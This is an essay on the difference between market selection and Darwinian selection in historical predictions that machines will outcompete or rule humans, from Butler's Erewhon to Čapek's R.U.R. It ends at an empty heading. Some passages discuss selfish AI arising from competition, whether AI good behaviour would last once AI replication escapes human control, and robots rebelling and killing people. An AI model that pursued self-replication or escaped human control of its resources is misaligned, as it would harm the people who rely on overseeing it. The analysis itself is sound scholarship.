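# Market selection and Darwinian selection in visions of machines outcompeting humans

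## What is the difference between market selection and Darwinian selection?

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would outcompete people. Novelists, economists, engineers and roboticists have since made many similar predictions. A *succession vision* is a text that predicts machines will replace or rule humanity. Succession visions tend to borrow the vocabulary of evolution, describing machines that vary and descend from earlier machines, with the fitter ones spreading and the others dying out. This vocabulary fits both market selection and Darwinian selection, which are quite different processes.

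Under market selection, a kind of machine becomes common because people buy it. Factories keep making a design as long as buyers pay for it, and stop when nobody does. Under Darwinian selection, a kind of machine becomes common because it copies itself. Each machine has to obtain the materials and energy for its own copies, and it can keep making them whether or not people want them.

Both ideas were written down within a decade of Darwin's book. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, quotes the American botanist Asa Gray, who in 1860 compared the origin of species to the development of boats. People fit an old boat with a new rudder, choose the best sorts for each use and let the rest go out of service, until one original boat has become the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Gray called this natural selection, although the users of the boats do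 all the choosing. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall, then a young fellow at Cambridge, imagined a machine that could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The machines that supplied themselves most easily with fuel would have the best chance of staying active, without any user choosing among them.

Gray's boats and Marshall's machines differ in their *selector*, which is whatever determines which machines get copied and which disappear. In *market selection*, machines, or the firms that make them, persist because buyers pay for them. In *Darwinian selection*, in the narrow sense used from here on, machines persist by making copies of themselves and getting the resources to do so, whoever benefits. Many writers use "Darwinian" or "natural selection" for both processes, and the standard definition covers both.

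### Why the word "evolution" does not tell them apart

That standard definition comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the result perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The first condition is variation, meaning that individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The second is that individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates. The third is heredity, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed as well. While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

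Lewontin stressed how little this requires. The conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture instead of genes. They also don't specify why some variants leave more offspring than others, and they don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster, because the faster strain makes up more and more of the population.

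These conditions are general enough to cover both processes. Marshall's machines meet them about as directly as animals do. For markets, the conditions need some reinterpretation, which Boudry and Friederich provide in *The Selfish Machine?*. Products on sale differ from one another. New products mostly descend from earlier ones and so form a *lineage*, a series of machines or models each derived from an earlier one. Some product lines flourish and others go extinct, depending on what consumers buy.

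Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small market designed to meet Lewontin's conditions. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, answered arithmetic problems for a simulated currency over 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model with each task. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The language model wrote the new agent's prompt by revising that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

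The researchers ran this market under two payment rules. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When output length cost money and wrong answers did not, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents did not know which rule applied and had no feedback or memory, so the change came from which prompts got copied. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which the program removed and replaced agents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the rewriting step may still favour careful answers. If it does, accuracy fell to 10% despite that tendency.

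This counts as natural selection by Lewontin's definition. It is also market selection, since a program, not the agents themselves, made the copies, and money determined which prompts it copied.

George Price, a theorist of population genetics, wanted an even wider definition. In *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, he counts a process as selection if the amount of each thing afterwards depends non-randomly on some property it had before. A natural force or a person's preference can cause this. His examples include crystals growing in a solution, someone taking a book from a bookcase, and the "rise and fall of firms and products".

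Even if machines evolve, then, we can infer very little from that about what they will become. Boudry and Friederich raise this objection to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who predicted in 2023 that competition would produce selfish AI systems. They argue that Hendrycks establishes only Lewontin's minimal conditions, while his conclusions depend on selection being blind, with no intelligent agent choosing what to keep.

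### Three tests

Three questions can separate the selectors where Lewontin's conditions cannot. Who makes the copies? What pays for them? Whose preferences, if anyone's, decide?

The difference between market and Darwinian selection depends on who decides to make the copies, rather than who physically builds them. If robots in a plant assembled other robots without human help, but only when a customer placed an order, that would still be market selection, because production would stop when the orders stopped. Darwinian selection would need robots that start the next copy on their own initiative.

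Every copy also requires resources such as metal, electricity and computing time. Under market selection, buyers pay for these resources, or investors do because they expect buyers later. Under Darwinian selection, the machine obtains them itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) illustrates, for software, that who controls the resources can matter more than who designs the machines. AI systems already help design their successors, but as long as people allocate the computing resources, people determine which lineages grow.

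A machine under market selection spreads by suiting whoever pays for it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) bases a reassuring argument on this. Organisms had to compete for resources and so evolved a drive to acquire them and keep rivals away, whereas users select AI systems for being useful, which if anything favours servility and flattery. This argument depends on people doing the selecting. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also starts from the observation that humans now decide which AI systems get deployed, funded and replicated, but raises the question of whether the resulting good behaviour would last once replication no longer depended on those decisions. Even while people do the selecting, the preferences that count are those of buyers, who are seldom the only people a machine affects.

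A single case can mix market and Darwinian selection. A machine that sold its services and spent the proceeds on copies of itself would depend on buyers for money, but it would decide whether to make the copies, and it would need to please buyers only to earn income.

### Breeding, deliberate and unconscious

*Breeding*, or artificial selection, is selection in which people decide, knowingly or not, which variants reproduce. The animals still produce the offspring, but the breeder determines which of them get the chance. Darwin began *The Origin of Species* with breeding, and what struck him most was that domestic races show adaptation to "man's use or fancy" and not to their own good. His examples include the hens that poultry keepers called everlasting layers, which never want to sit on their eggs. A line of hens like that would presumably die out within a generation in the wild, but people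 breed more of them on farms.

Some breeding is deliberate, and Darwin called this kind methodical. He describes sheep breeders in Saxony who put each merino on a table and studied it closely three times, months apart. They marked and classed the animals so that only the very best bred. The pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright used to claim that he could produce any given feather in three years but would need six for head and beak.

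Darwin thought that what he called unconscious selection mattered more. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from his own best ones, with no plan to alter the breed, but Darwin argued that over centuries owners like him do alter it. His most telling example is two flocks of Leicester sheep, which Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess had bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected an outside cross, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties, a result neither man had intended or could have expected.

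Market selection resembles this unconscious kind of breeding. Someone who buys the better of two machines wants a job done this year and isn't trying to shape the machines of the next century, but the purchases accumulate as the pointer keeper's choices do. The two differ in where variation comes from. A breeder mostly waits for a useful difference to appear, since in Darwin's formula nature gives the variations and man adds them up, while an engineer can introduce one on purpose. That affects how fast a lineage changes and how much it can change in one step, but people do the selecting in both cases.

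Two weaknesses of breeding carry over to markets. The first, which Darwin observed, is that breeders can hardly select for anything that does not show on the outside. Buyers likewise pay for what they can see or measure. The second comes from what he called correlation of growth, in which parts of an organism vary together, so that selecting for one changes others. Traits also varied together in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. Across 1,751 agents, those that wrote more also got more sums right, with a correlation of 0.82, so a payment rule that priced only length ruined accuracy.

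Breeding also fails where people cannot control mating. Darwin wrote that distinct breeds of cat rarely lasted in Britain, however much their owners valued them, because cats roam at night. Domestication can also be partial. Darwin noted that animals kept by peoples without settled farming often had to find their own food for part of the year, so natural selection continued to shape them alongside their keepers' choices. According to Boudry and Friederich, biologists most commonly judge whether a lineage is domesticated by who controls its reproduction, and a domesticated lineage that comes to reproduce without human control is *feral*. They caution that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would have domesticated them in this sense.

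### Selection among products and selection among firms

Gray's boats compete as products. Firms compete too, and a firm's fate can differ from its product's. A company may drop a failed machine and prosper, or go bankrupt with a good one in its catalogue. The classic account of selection among firms is the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which challenges the assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty, Alchian argued, each possible action has a range of possible outcomes, and firms can't use "maximise profit" to choose between actions whose ranges overlap. He looked instead at which firms remain. Those that realise positive profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do.

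The standard for success in a market is relative to the competitors that actually exist, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. To show that this outcome needs no foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where traffic will still be moving later, even though the travellers didn't know. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, the pattern of travel would change without any driver changing course.

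Alchian then added purposeful behavior back into his account. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and they innovate, sometimes by copying badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Economists dispute how reliably efficient firms survive this process, and Alchian himself gave luck a large role. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss is even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence of merit unless we know how many firms started.

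One of his examples concerns machines and workers. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to employ less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others and a better chance of surviving. In time, the surviving firms use more equipment per worker, on average, than the old population did, even though none of them changed its methods or decided to replace workers with machines.

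This is still market selection, because a firm that cannot attract buyers' money fails. But buyers' preferences now affect the machine only indirectly. A customer who picks the cheaper cloth has no opinion of the loom. Buyers judge what the firm sells, rather than judging the machine itself as they do when it is the product, and the firm's machines stay in use only if the firm stays in business.

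### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the outcome can depend on the selector. Two types of machine start out equal in number. Type A serves buyers well, while type B is worse at that but good at gathering resources. The *fitness* of a type is the expected number of copies each machine of that type leaves in the next period. A machine that stays in use counts as a copy of itself. A fitness of 1.2 therefore turns 100 machines into an expected 120.

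Suppose first that copies come only from purchases, with a fitness of 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B. After ten periods, 100 machines of type A have grown to about 619 and 100 of type B have fallen to about 35, so A makes up 95% of the total.

Now suppose the machines copy themselves, and each type's fitness depends on how well it gathers what it needs. A's fitness is 1.0 and B's is 1.1. After ten periods there are still 100 machines of type A but about 259 of type B, which is 72% of the total. A has become a minority without shrinking, as the slower strain does in Lewontin's broth. If materials ran short, B would presumably make some of its extra copies from materials A would otherwise have used, and A would decline in number as well.

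Price's mathematics covers both runs with one formula. If *w* is fitness and *x* is a property of the machines, selection changes the average of *x* in one period by

Δx̄ = Cov(*w*, *x*) / w̄,

where Cov(*w*, *x*) is the covariance, a measure of how far fitness and the property rise and fall together, and w̄ is average fitness. Let *x* be 1 for type A and 0 for type B, so that its average is simply A's share. Average fitness at the start is 1.05 under either selector. With purchases the covariance is +0.075, and A's share goes from 50% to 57.1% in one period. With self-copying it is −0.025, and A's share falls to 47.6%. The machines are the same and the population as a whole grows equally fast in that first period, but the sign has flipped.

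In mixed cases, suppose purchases have weight *m* in each type's growth and self-copying has the remaining 1 − *m*. The fitness of A is then 1.2*m* + 1.0(1 − *m*), or 1 + 0.2*m*, and that of B is 0.9*m* + 1.1(1 − *m*), or 1.1 − 0.2*m*. A grows faster than B only if 0.4*m* is greater than 0.1, so *m* must exceed 0.25.

| Weight of purchases (*m*) | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | A's share after ten periods |
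|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 36% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 28% |

The threshold of 0.25 is B's lead under self-copying (0.1) divided by the sum of that lead and A's lead under purchases (0.3). It depends on the figures chosen for the example and carries no information about real machines. If B's lead had also been 0.3, A would have needed purchases to carry more than half the weight. Whatever the figures, the same two machines can have opposite fates under the two selectors, provided that the one buyers prefer is not also better at gathering resources. The calculation also holds *m* fixed for all ten periods. If self-copying gradually replaced purchases, the population would move down the table, and type A could lead for a long time before it began to lose ground.

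## Which selector did Samuel Butler rely on?

Asa Gray compared species with boats in *Darwin on the Origin of Species*, his review of Darwin's book in the *Atlantic Monthly* of July 1860. His boats do not reproduce, and their users do all the choosing. But if boats "could engender", Gray wrote, their variations would no doubt pass to their offspring, as those of domestic cattle do. Farmers choose which cattle reproduce, so even these imaginary boats would evolve by selective breeding.

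Gray then extended the comparison to steam. Shipbuilders could have put an engine into an old vessel, but it was wiser to build a new one on a modified plan, and he suggested that this might correspond to the separate creation of a species. He was arguing that gradual change and special creation could both have happened, and boats suited the argument because builders both modify existing designs and create new ones. *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls the passage perhaps the first published analogy between evolution in nature and evolution in technology. Gray drew no predictions from it, but three years later Samuel Butler made a similar comparison and concluded that machines would subjugate the human race.

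### The letter of 1863

Butler read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand, and he understood the theory well. In December 1862 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his dialogue on Darwin, which was reprinted posthumously in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker explains natural selection through the cats that European settlers had brought with them. The cats bred almost unchecked on the sheep runs and had long since thinned out the quail. Once they had thinned out the larks too, famine would kill the weaker and slower cats and leave the strongest and smartest. The speaker compares this to the culling farmers used to improve their flocks, although nobody was culling the feral cats.

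Samuel Butler named usefulness to humans as the selector of machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". He wrote that "subservience to the use of man has played that part among machines" that natural selection plays among animals and plants. Butler traced machines from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and proposed that they formed a new kingdom, which had arisen after the animals as the animals had arisen after the plants. He named the selector while describing the task of sorting this kingdom into genera and species, which he regretted knowing too little to do.

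Butler contrasted "human selection" with natural selection in a footnote about his tobacco pipe. The small knob under the bowl had once been broad and flat, to keep the hot pipe from marking a table. By 1863 it had shrunk to a useless remnant, like the rudimentary organs of animals. Butler thought such remnants were rarer in machines because human selection works faster than natural selection, though less reliably, since people make mistakes that nature avoids in the long run. He also thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction because everyone would be using watches.

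Butler moved quickly from the usefulness of machines to the subjection of people to them. He argued that people keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and that self-regulation will do for machines what intellect has done for humanity. Over the ages, he predicted, people would become the inferior race. They would feed and repair the machines, help to produce their young, and stand to them as the horse and the dog now stand to people. Butler expected this to be fairly comfortable, because machines would depend on human care and could not eat people, and so would probably treat them kindly. He nevertheless demanded the immediate destruction of every machine. If readers replied that this was impossible, he argued, that proved their servitude had already begun.

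The superior machines in the letter have no ambition, avarice or jealousy, and their minds are perpetually calm. This fits the selector Butler had named, because machines that people choose for their use don't need a drive to gather resources when their users supply them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the same argument about AI systems. The machines' lack of ambition fits less well with Butler's claim that they will hold "the real supremacy over the world", since he never explains what such contented machines would want to overrule us about.

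### Machines as limbs

In July 1865 Butler, by then back in England, published two articles that contradicted each other. "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of the letter, came out in a London paper on 1 July. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts") appeared in *The Press* on 29 July. In it Butler wrote that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, had been mistaken to treat machines as separate creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind.

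Butler now proposed that a machine is an extra limb. An ape that learned to carry a stick had in effect lengthened its arm, and its descendants became the "machinate mammal", an animal that adds parts to its body on purpose. To Butler, an umbrella was an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book held part of its owner's memory, and a railway train was a foot that five hundred people could own at once. He held that natural selection preserved these limbs, which passed down the generations with modifications like any other part of the body.

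In Butler's 1863 letter, watches compete with clocks, and machines in general gain on people. In "Lucubratio Ebria", the competitors are people together with their equipment, and a machine spreads because it helps whoever has it. On this view, there is no separate race of machines to take over. Present-day claims that humans and AI could reproduce as one unit are similar.

Butler instead places the conflict between rich and poor. A rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself and go to England whenever he likes, while a poor man can go only as far as his legs will take him. Butler, at least half joking, described the two as different species, proposed rating men by the horsepower they could afford to set in motion, and called the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. Which mechanical limbs a person gets depends on money, and people go on making the machines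 because other people want them.

### *The Book of the Machines*

Butler put both views into his novel *Erewhon*, published in March 1872. Its narrator finds a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them. The translation fills three chapters and contains the fullest version of the argument.

The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, begins with consciousness. Anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball of rock would have denied that minds could come from it, yet they did. The fact that machines have little consciousness now therefore does not guarantee that they will not have more later, just as a mollusc has little and its distant relatives have a great deal. The writer fears no existing machine, but he is alarmed by how fast machines are turning into something different.

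Butler next has this author state the case for market selection, as an objection to the author's own view. The objector says that machines act for our advantage and never for their own. A machine that stops giving the service people expect is doomed to extinction, so machines owe their existence and progress to meeting human wants, and must always remain our inferiors. The author disputes little of this except the conclusion. He replies that machines "serve that they may rule", and that a servant can become a master by imperceptible steps.

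His first reason is that people depend on machines. If they lost every machine, including knives, levers and clothing, along with all machine-made food and the knowledge of how to make more, all but a few miserable survivors would die within six weeks. Steam power had deepened this dependence by allowing the population to grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food.

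Butler's second reason is competition. Lower animals improve because they struggle with one another and the stronger ones breed. Machines cannot struggle, so they have "got man to do their struggling for them". Someone who encourages good machines and scraps bad ones does well, while someone who doesn't falls behind his competitors and perhaps dies. This mechanism, which Butler did not have in 1863, works at two levels, because people select among machines while competition selects among people. Alchian's example of rising wages has the same structure, in that the surviving firms end up with more equipment per worker although no owner set out to replace workers.

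The treatise blames buyers for letting this happen. It says that machines have exploited a "grovelling preference" for material over spiritual interests, and that the mass of mankind will go along with any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a cheaper rate. Butler had written about use in 1863 and hardly mentioned money, but by 1872 he was describing a market with cheap goods and rival users.

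The chapter then addresses an objection from some of the author's acquaintances, who maintain that machines can never be alive because they have no reproductive system. He answers that other machines have systematically produced nearly every existing machine. People have to make them do it, but insects also make many plants reproduce. Red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee (the bumblebee), yet nobody infers that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

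He also answers the obvious follow-up objections. To the objection that thimbles are made by a machine and not by other thimbles, he replies that a butterfly's egg does not hatch into a butterfly either. He suggests that a few types of machine might do all the breeding for the rest, as a few ants do for a colony. No steam engine has ever made another, he argues, because an engine is less like an animal than like a city. Each of its parts comes from machines that specialise in making that part.

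Only one opponent seriously tries to answer the treatise, and Butler gives him the argument of "Lucubratio Ebria". He argues that machines are limbs kept outside the body, so a man digging with a spade has a longer forearm and a new kind of hand. His fear is nearly the reverse of the first author's. He fears that machines will make competition among people too mild. By equalising men's powers, they would allow people of poor physique to survive and pass on their weakness, until the body became a useless remnant and a man was nothing but soul and mechanism.

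The Erewhonians side with the first author and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. The civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country.

### Was he mocking Darwin?

Early reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity. In a preface dated June 1872, Butler wrote that nothing could be further from his intention than laughing at Darwin, though he blamed himself for not explaining the chapters. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that later commentators disagree about whether he meant to support or criticise the theory.

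Butler's earlier dealings with Darwin support the denial. Darwin came across Butler's 1862 dialogue, probably in March 1863, and sent it to a magazine editor, praising its clear and accurate view of his theory. In 1865 Butler wrote to Darwin that he had always delighted in the *Origin*. Butler wrote his books arguing that Darwin owed a great deal to earlier evolutionists only later.

It doesn't follow that he believed the prophecy. In the same preface, Butler called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", which he thought readers should have connected with a book he declined to name. He presumably knew the weaknesses of an argument he had made specious on purpose, and he had been publishing the case against it since 1865. He had also written in 1863 that machines do not evolve as Darwin's animals do, because human use takes the place of natural selection. People who argue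 over whether the chapters were mockery tend to assume that his machines do evolve that way.

### The three tests

The first test is who decides that more copies will be made. In all of these texts, people do. The clover argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a reproductive system has to fit inside one body, but it doesn't address who makes this decision. A bumblebee visits clover for food and doesn't decide how much clover there should be, whereas a manufacturer decides whether to build another engine and stops when nobody orders one. People also decide whether to run the machines that build other machines.

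Butler emphasizes that steam engines feed themselves, which bears on what pays for copies of them. A spade runs on the bread its user eats, whereas an engine burns coal in its own stomach, which the treatise counts as a great step towards life. But the engine depends on people to obtain the coal. Butler lists colliers, coal merchants, the crews of coal trains and ships, and the stoker, and calls them an army of servants. They are also employees and traders who work for money that comes from whoever buys what the engine produces.

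The third test is whose preferences decide. People's preferences do, but the treatise disputes this by denying that anyone's preferences are free. A train driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but he only pleases to stop where his masters have told him to, because they provide his food and warmth much as he provides the engine's. Butler then asks whether the people who direct the driver are any freer, but the narrator omits that argument as too obscure. These people matter most, since owners and customers do the selecting. Even a complete proof that their wants have causes would not change who selects. The machine would still spread by satisfying those wants, and it would stop spreading if the wants changed.

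Butler therefore relied on market selection, although in his 1863 account people choose machines for their usefulness and price plays almost no part. *Babbage Meets Darwin* similarly describes *Erewhon* as a story in which market economics drives people and machines to evolve together.

### Dependence and rule

Selection for usefulness explains well enough why people grow more dependent on machines. They adopt a machine because it helps them, arrange their work and even the size of their population around it, and eventually cannot give it up without hardship. But machines can be indispensable without ruling people, because one party rules another only when its preferences prevail in a conflict between them.

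Butler's own illustrations show the difference between dependence and control. To show how closely the interests of two races can be tied together, he imagined that every animal in Great Britain except man had died and that some catastrophe had ended all foreign trade. He concluded that the loss of human life would be fearful. At the end of the same letter, he treats our inability to destroy the machines as proof that they have enslaved us. By that standard, the British of 1863 were also enslaved by their cattle, because they could not do without them. The work he describes as servitude doesn't prove enslavement either. Butler was a sheep farmer, and shepherds also feed their animals, doctor them and help with births. The shepherd is still in charge because he decides which sheep breed and which are slaughtered.

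People can also depend on machinery in general and still be free to scrap any particular machine. The treatise concedes this when it says that machines bear no malice towards a man who destroys a whole race of them, provided he creates a better one. Such a man can no longer live without machines, but he still chooses among them, and as long as he does, they will keep changing in whatever direction suits him.

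The argument from competition is harder to answer. Suppose two mill owners without engines each rate their lives overall at 10. If only one installs an engine, his rating rises to 12 and his rival's falls to 4. If both do, both ratings fall to 7. Each is better off installing an engine whatever the other does, since 12 beats 10 and 7 beats 4, so both install one and end up worse off than they started. The numbers are invented and leave out customers, who gain from cheaper cloth, but the example shows that people can lose control of how machinery changes their lives even when every engine does what its owner wants.

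In this example the other mill owner sets the terms, whereas Butler writes of machines that serve only on their own terms. One owner can't escape those terms by smashing only his own engine, because he would drop from 7 to 4. Both could escape by agreeing to smash their engines together, which is roughly what the Erewhonians did with a national ban. They suffered heavily for it, but they managed it, so by the standard of the 1863 letter the machines had not enslaved them.

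Machines could rule only if they had preferences of their own that could conflict with ours. This may be why the treatise starts with consciousness. It establishes only that machines could become conscious, and selection for usefulness gives little reason to expect that they will, because buyers would avoid a machine that defied them, at least if they could recognise it before buying it.

### Reproductive organs

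Butler contradicted himself in 1863 about how machines would reproduce. He first wrote that the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands". A few sentences later he wrote that machines depend on man to continue their species until their reproductive organs have developed, in a manner hardly conceivable yet. When he reused the first passage in 1872, he dropped the word "always" and wrote that the machines' existence depended on ours only "in a great measure".

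He also suggested that the organs might appear because people would want them. In the letter, he joked that nothing would please our infatuated race more than a fertile union between two steam engines. In the treatise, he makes the same point soberly by having its author argue that machines have only the germ of a true reproductive system at present, but that people spend an incalculable amount of labour on making machines breed better because they believe it to be in their interest. The author adds that engines had only recently acquired stomachs and that an equally large step in reproduction might follow. He wonders how much simpler the whole system might become in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years.

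Buyers were already paying for some of the features that a machine without an owner would need. The treatise describes engines that oil themselves, regulate their own strength with a governor and signal their needs to the people who tend them, and it observes that improvements which guard a machine against emergencies are the ones "being selected for perpetuity". An owner wants these features because breakdowns cost him money, but they would be just as valuable to a machine that had no owner.

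Butler came closest to relying on a different selector when he revised his passage on machines treating people kindly. In 1863 Cellarius predicted kind treatment in his own voice. In the 1872 version, the treatise's author attributes the prediction to people he wants nothing to do with, who say that man need not worry about his happiness so long as he continues to be profitable to the machines. Under market selection, by contrast, machines last as long as they are profitable to man. The 1872 condition could threaten people only if machines could carry on without them, and in the same passage the machines still need people to conduct their wars with one another.

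Unlike Marshall, around 1867, and the novelist George Eliot, in 1879, Butler never described machines that supply and reproduce themselves. He also didn't say who would decide when a fertile steam engine would breed. If its owner decided, the engine would be livestock, like the cattle Gray had compared his boats to.

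## Which visions had machines survive by reproducing themselves?

Butler's machines could not reproduce without people, but about five years before *Erewhon* appeared, Alfred Marshall had imagined machines that could. He described them in "Ye Machine", a paper he read to the Grote Club, a small discussion society in Cambridge, in about 1867. Hardly anyone knew of the paper, which was not published until 1994.

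### Marshall's machine

Marshall later became one of the founders of modern economics, but in the 1860s he was working on philosophy. He designed a machine as a thought experiment to explore how much of the mind a purely physical mechanism could explain. The machine has sensors, moving parts and many wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine joins them with a loose band, and each repetition tightens the band until one wheel pulls the other around. *Babbage Meets Darwin* classifies this as a form of associative learning.

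Marshall uses reproduction to explain how machines could develop instincts. The machines would make slightly varying copies of themselves, and those best at finding fuel would last longest. Useful behaviour would thus accumulate over generations, so a new machine would start with habits it had not learned.

All three tests point to Darwinian selection, since the machines make their own copies, find their own fuel and have no buyers to please. Marshall wrote about machines running longer, but fitness depends on how many copies they leave. A machine that ran twice as long as its rivals but made copies a third as often would leave fewer descendants. He presumably assumed, without saying so, that machines with plenty of fuel would both run longer and make copies more often.

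According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Marshall thought natural selection might help these machines evolve cooperation, communication, strong sympathy and moral character. He also imagined a very powerful machine that discovered laws of nature unknown to us and dug for its own coal in places nobody had thought to look. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports no prediction by Marshall that such machines would displace people, so "Ye Machine" relies on Darwinian selection but is not a succession vision. It also shows that Darwinian selection need not favour selfishness in every respect, although machines that evolved sympathy for one another might have none for people.

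### Fitness and benefit

Marshall returned to natural selection in his economics. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, a textbook that he first published in 1890 and went on revising, warned readers not to confuse the fittest with the most beneficial. The organisms that tend to survive are those "best fitted to utilize the environment for their own purposes". Often they also do the most good to those around them, he wrote, but sometimes they do harm. Parasites can thrive on a host and give it nothing useful in return. (Marshall applied this idea to ethnic groups, in remarks that repeat the prejudices of his time.)

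Marshall added that the struggle for survival may fail to produce things that would be highly beneficial. In an economy, wanting or needing something does not bring it about unless someone offers suppliers adequate payment or some other benefit. Employees may want a share in running their factory, and clever young people may need technical training, but neither counts as demand without such an offer. In a footnote, he observed that a rich man's small want often influences business more than a poor man's great one.

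Under Darwinian selection, a machine's usefulness to people is at best a side effect of whatever helps it make copies, whereas a market at least ties its survival to benefiting those who can pay. Marshall also refused to treat survival in a market as proof of merit. A harmful trait can persist because it accompanies a valuable one, and he rejected the argument that any beneficial change to industry would already have happened through the struggle for survival.

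### George Eliot's two mechanisms

George Eliot included both market and Darwinian selection in "Shadows of the Coming Race," a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator argues with his friend Trost, who is confident that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns and sets aside the light ones. He wonders whether steel organisms will eventually replace us.

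Trost replies that machines are only limbs of the human body. Each new one needs human skill to build it, feed it and interpret its results, so if people ceased to exist, the machines would too. The narrator uses Trost's own optimism to argue that if machines need less tending as they improve, they might eventually need none. A machine could find and absorb the material to replace its worn parts, and later reproduce by splitting or budding. This might happen by human design or as an unforeseen result of some invention. After that, the narrator says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field".

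By then, however, the human population has already shrunk and weakened because machines have taken over so much work that people have nothing to do. All but a few inventors and thinkers have become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", and the thinkers have worn out their nerves trying to keep up with the machines. The loss of work is a result of market selection, because people keep choosing machines over human workers, and it could happen even if machines couldn't copy themselves.

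The biology in this part of the story is weak, because the narrator assumes that idle parents will have feeble children. Marshall accepted in *Principles of Economics* that parents seldom if ever pass on physical peculiarities they acquire during their lives, though he thought their general health might matter. The economic part does not depend on the biology, because people could lose their jobs, and with them their income and bargaining power, while staying healthy.

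Natural selection takes over once machines reproduce. Eliot's narrator defines the fittest as whatever is most persistent and most capable of absorbing new material into itself, whether or not it is useful to people. But a population that grows faster does not necessarily eliminate one that grows more slowly, as Lewontin's bacteria in ample broth show. Self-reproducing machines would displace people only by taking something people need, such as land or fuel. The narrator never says what they would take, only that people would subside "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". The earlier loss of work partly makes up for this omission, since machines would not have to take much from a population that was already dying out.

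Eliot kept some distance from the argument. When Trost asks whose premises these are, the narrator answers that nobody really believes them. Butler thought the chapter "cribbed" from *Erewhon*, which also describes machines as limbs and people as degenerating. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Eliot could quite possibly have reached the ideas independently, since she knew both Darwin and the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer, but she may also have been deliberately alluding to Butler's novel.

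### Robots that cannot reproduce

Interest in self-reproducing machines grew among scientists, novelists and the public in the early 1900s, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018). But the most famous artificial workers of the period, the robots in the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), could not reproduce. The play, which introduced the word "robot", is named after Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes workers out of artificial living matter and sells them all over the world.

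The plot begins with a loss of work like the one Eliot imagined. Robots are cheaper than people, so they take over the world's labour, and people stop having children. Governments buy robots as soldiers. When the robots rebel and surround the factory, the company's commercial manager tells his colleagues that demand, rather than the company, had always determined how many robots they made. The robots then kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They now face extinction themselves, because they wear out after some years and cannot have offspring, and the general manager's wife has burned the only instructions for making more.

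Čapek's robots spread entirely through market selection. The company decides to make each batch, customers pay for it, and their preferences determine which kinds of robot the company makes. The rebellion is not a form of selection, since robots that the factory has already sold carry it out. The play therefore separates the ability to destroy humanity from the ability to reproduce, which succession visions often combine. Machines might destroy humanity without having evolved by Darwinian selection and without being able to continue their kind afterwards. Čapek hints only in the last scene, when two robots fall in love, that a reproducing lineage may begin.

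### Von Neumann's construction

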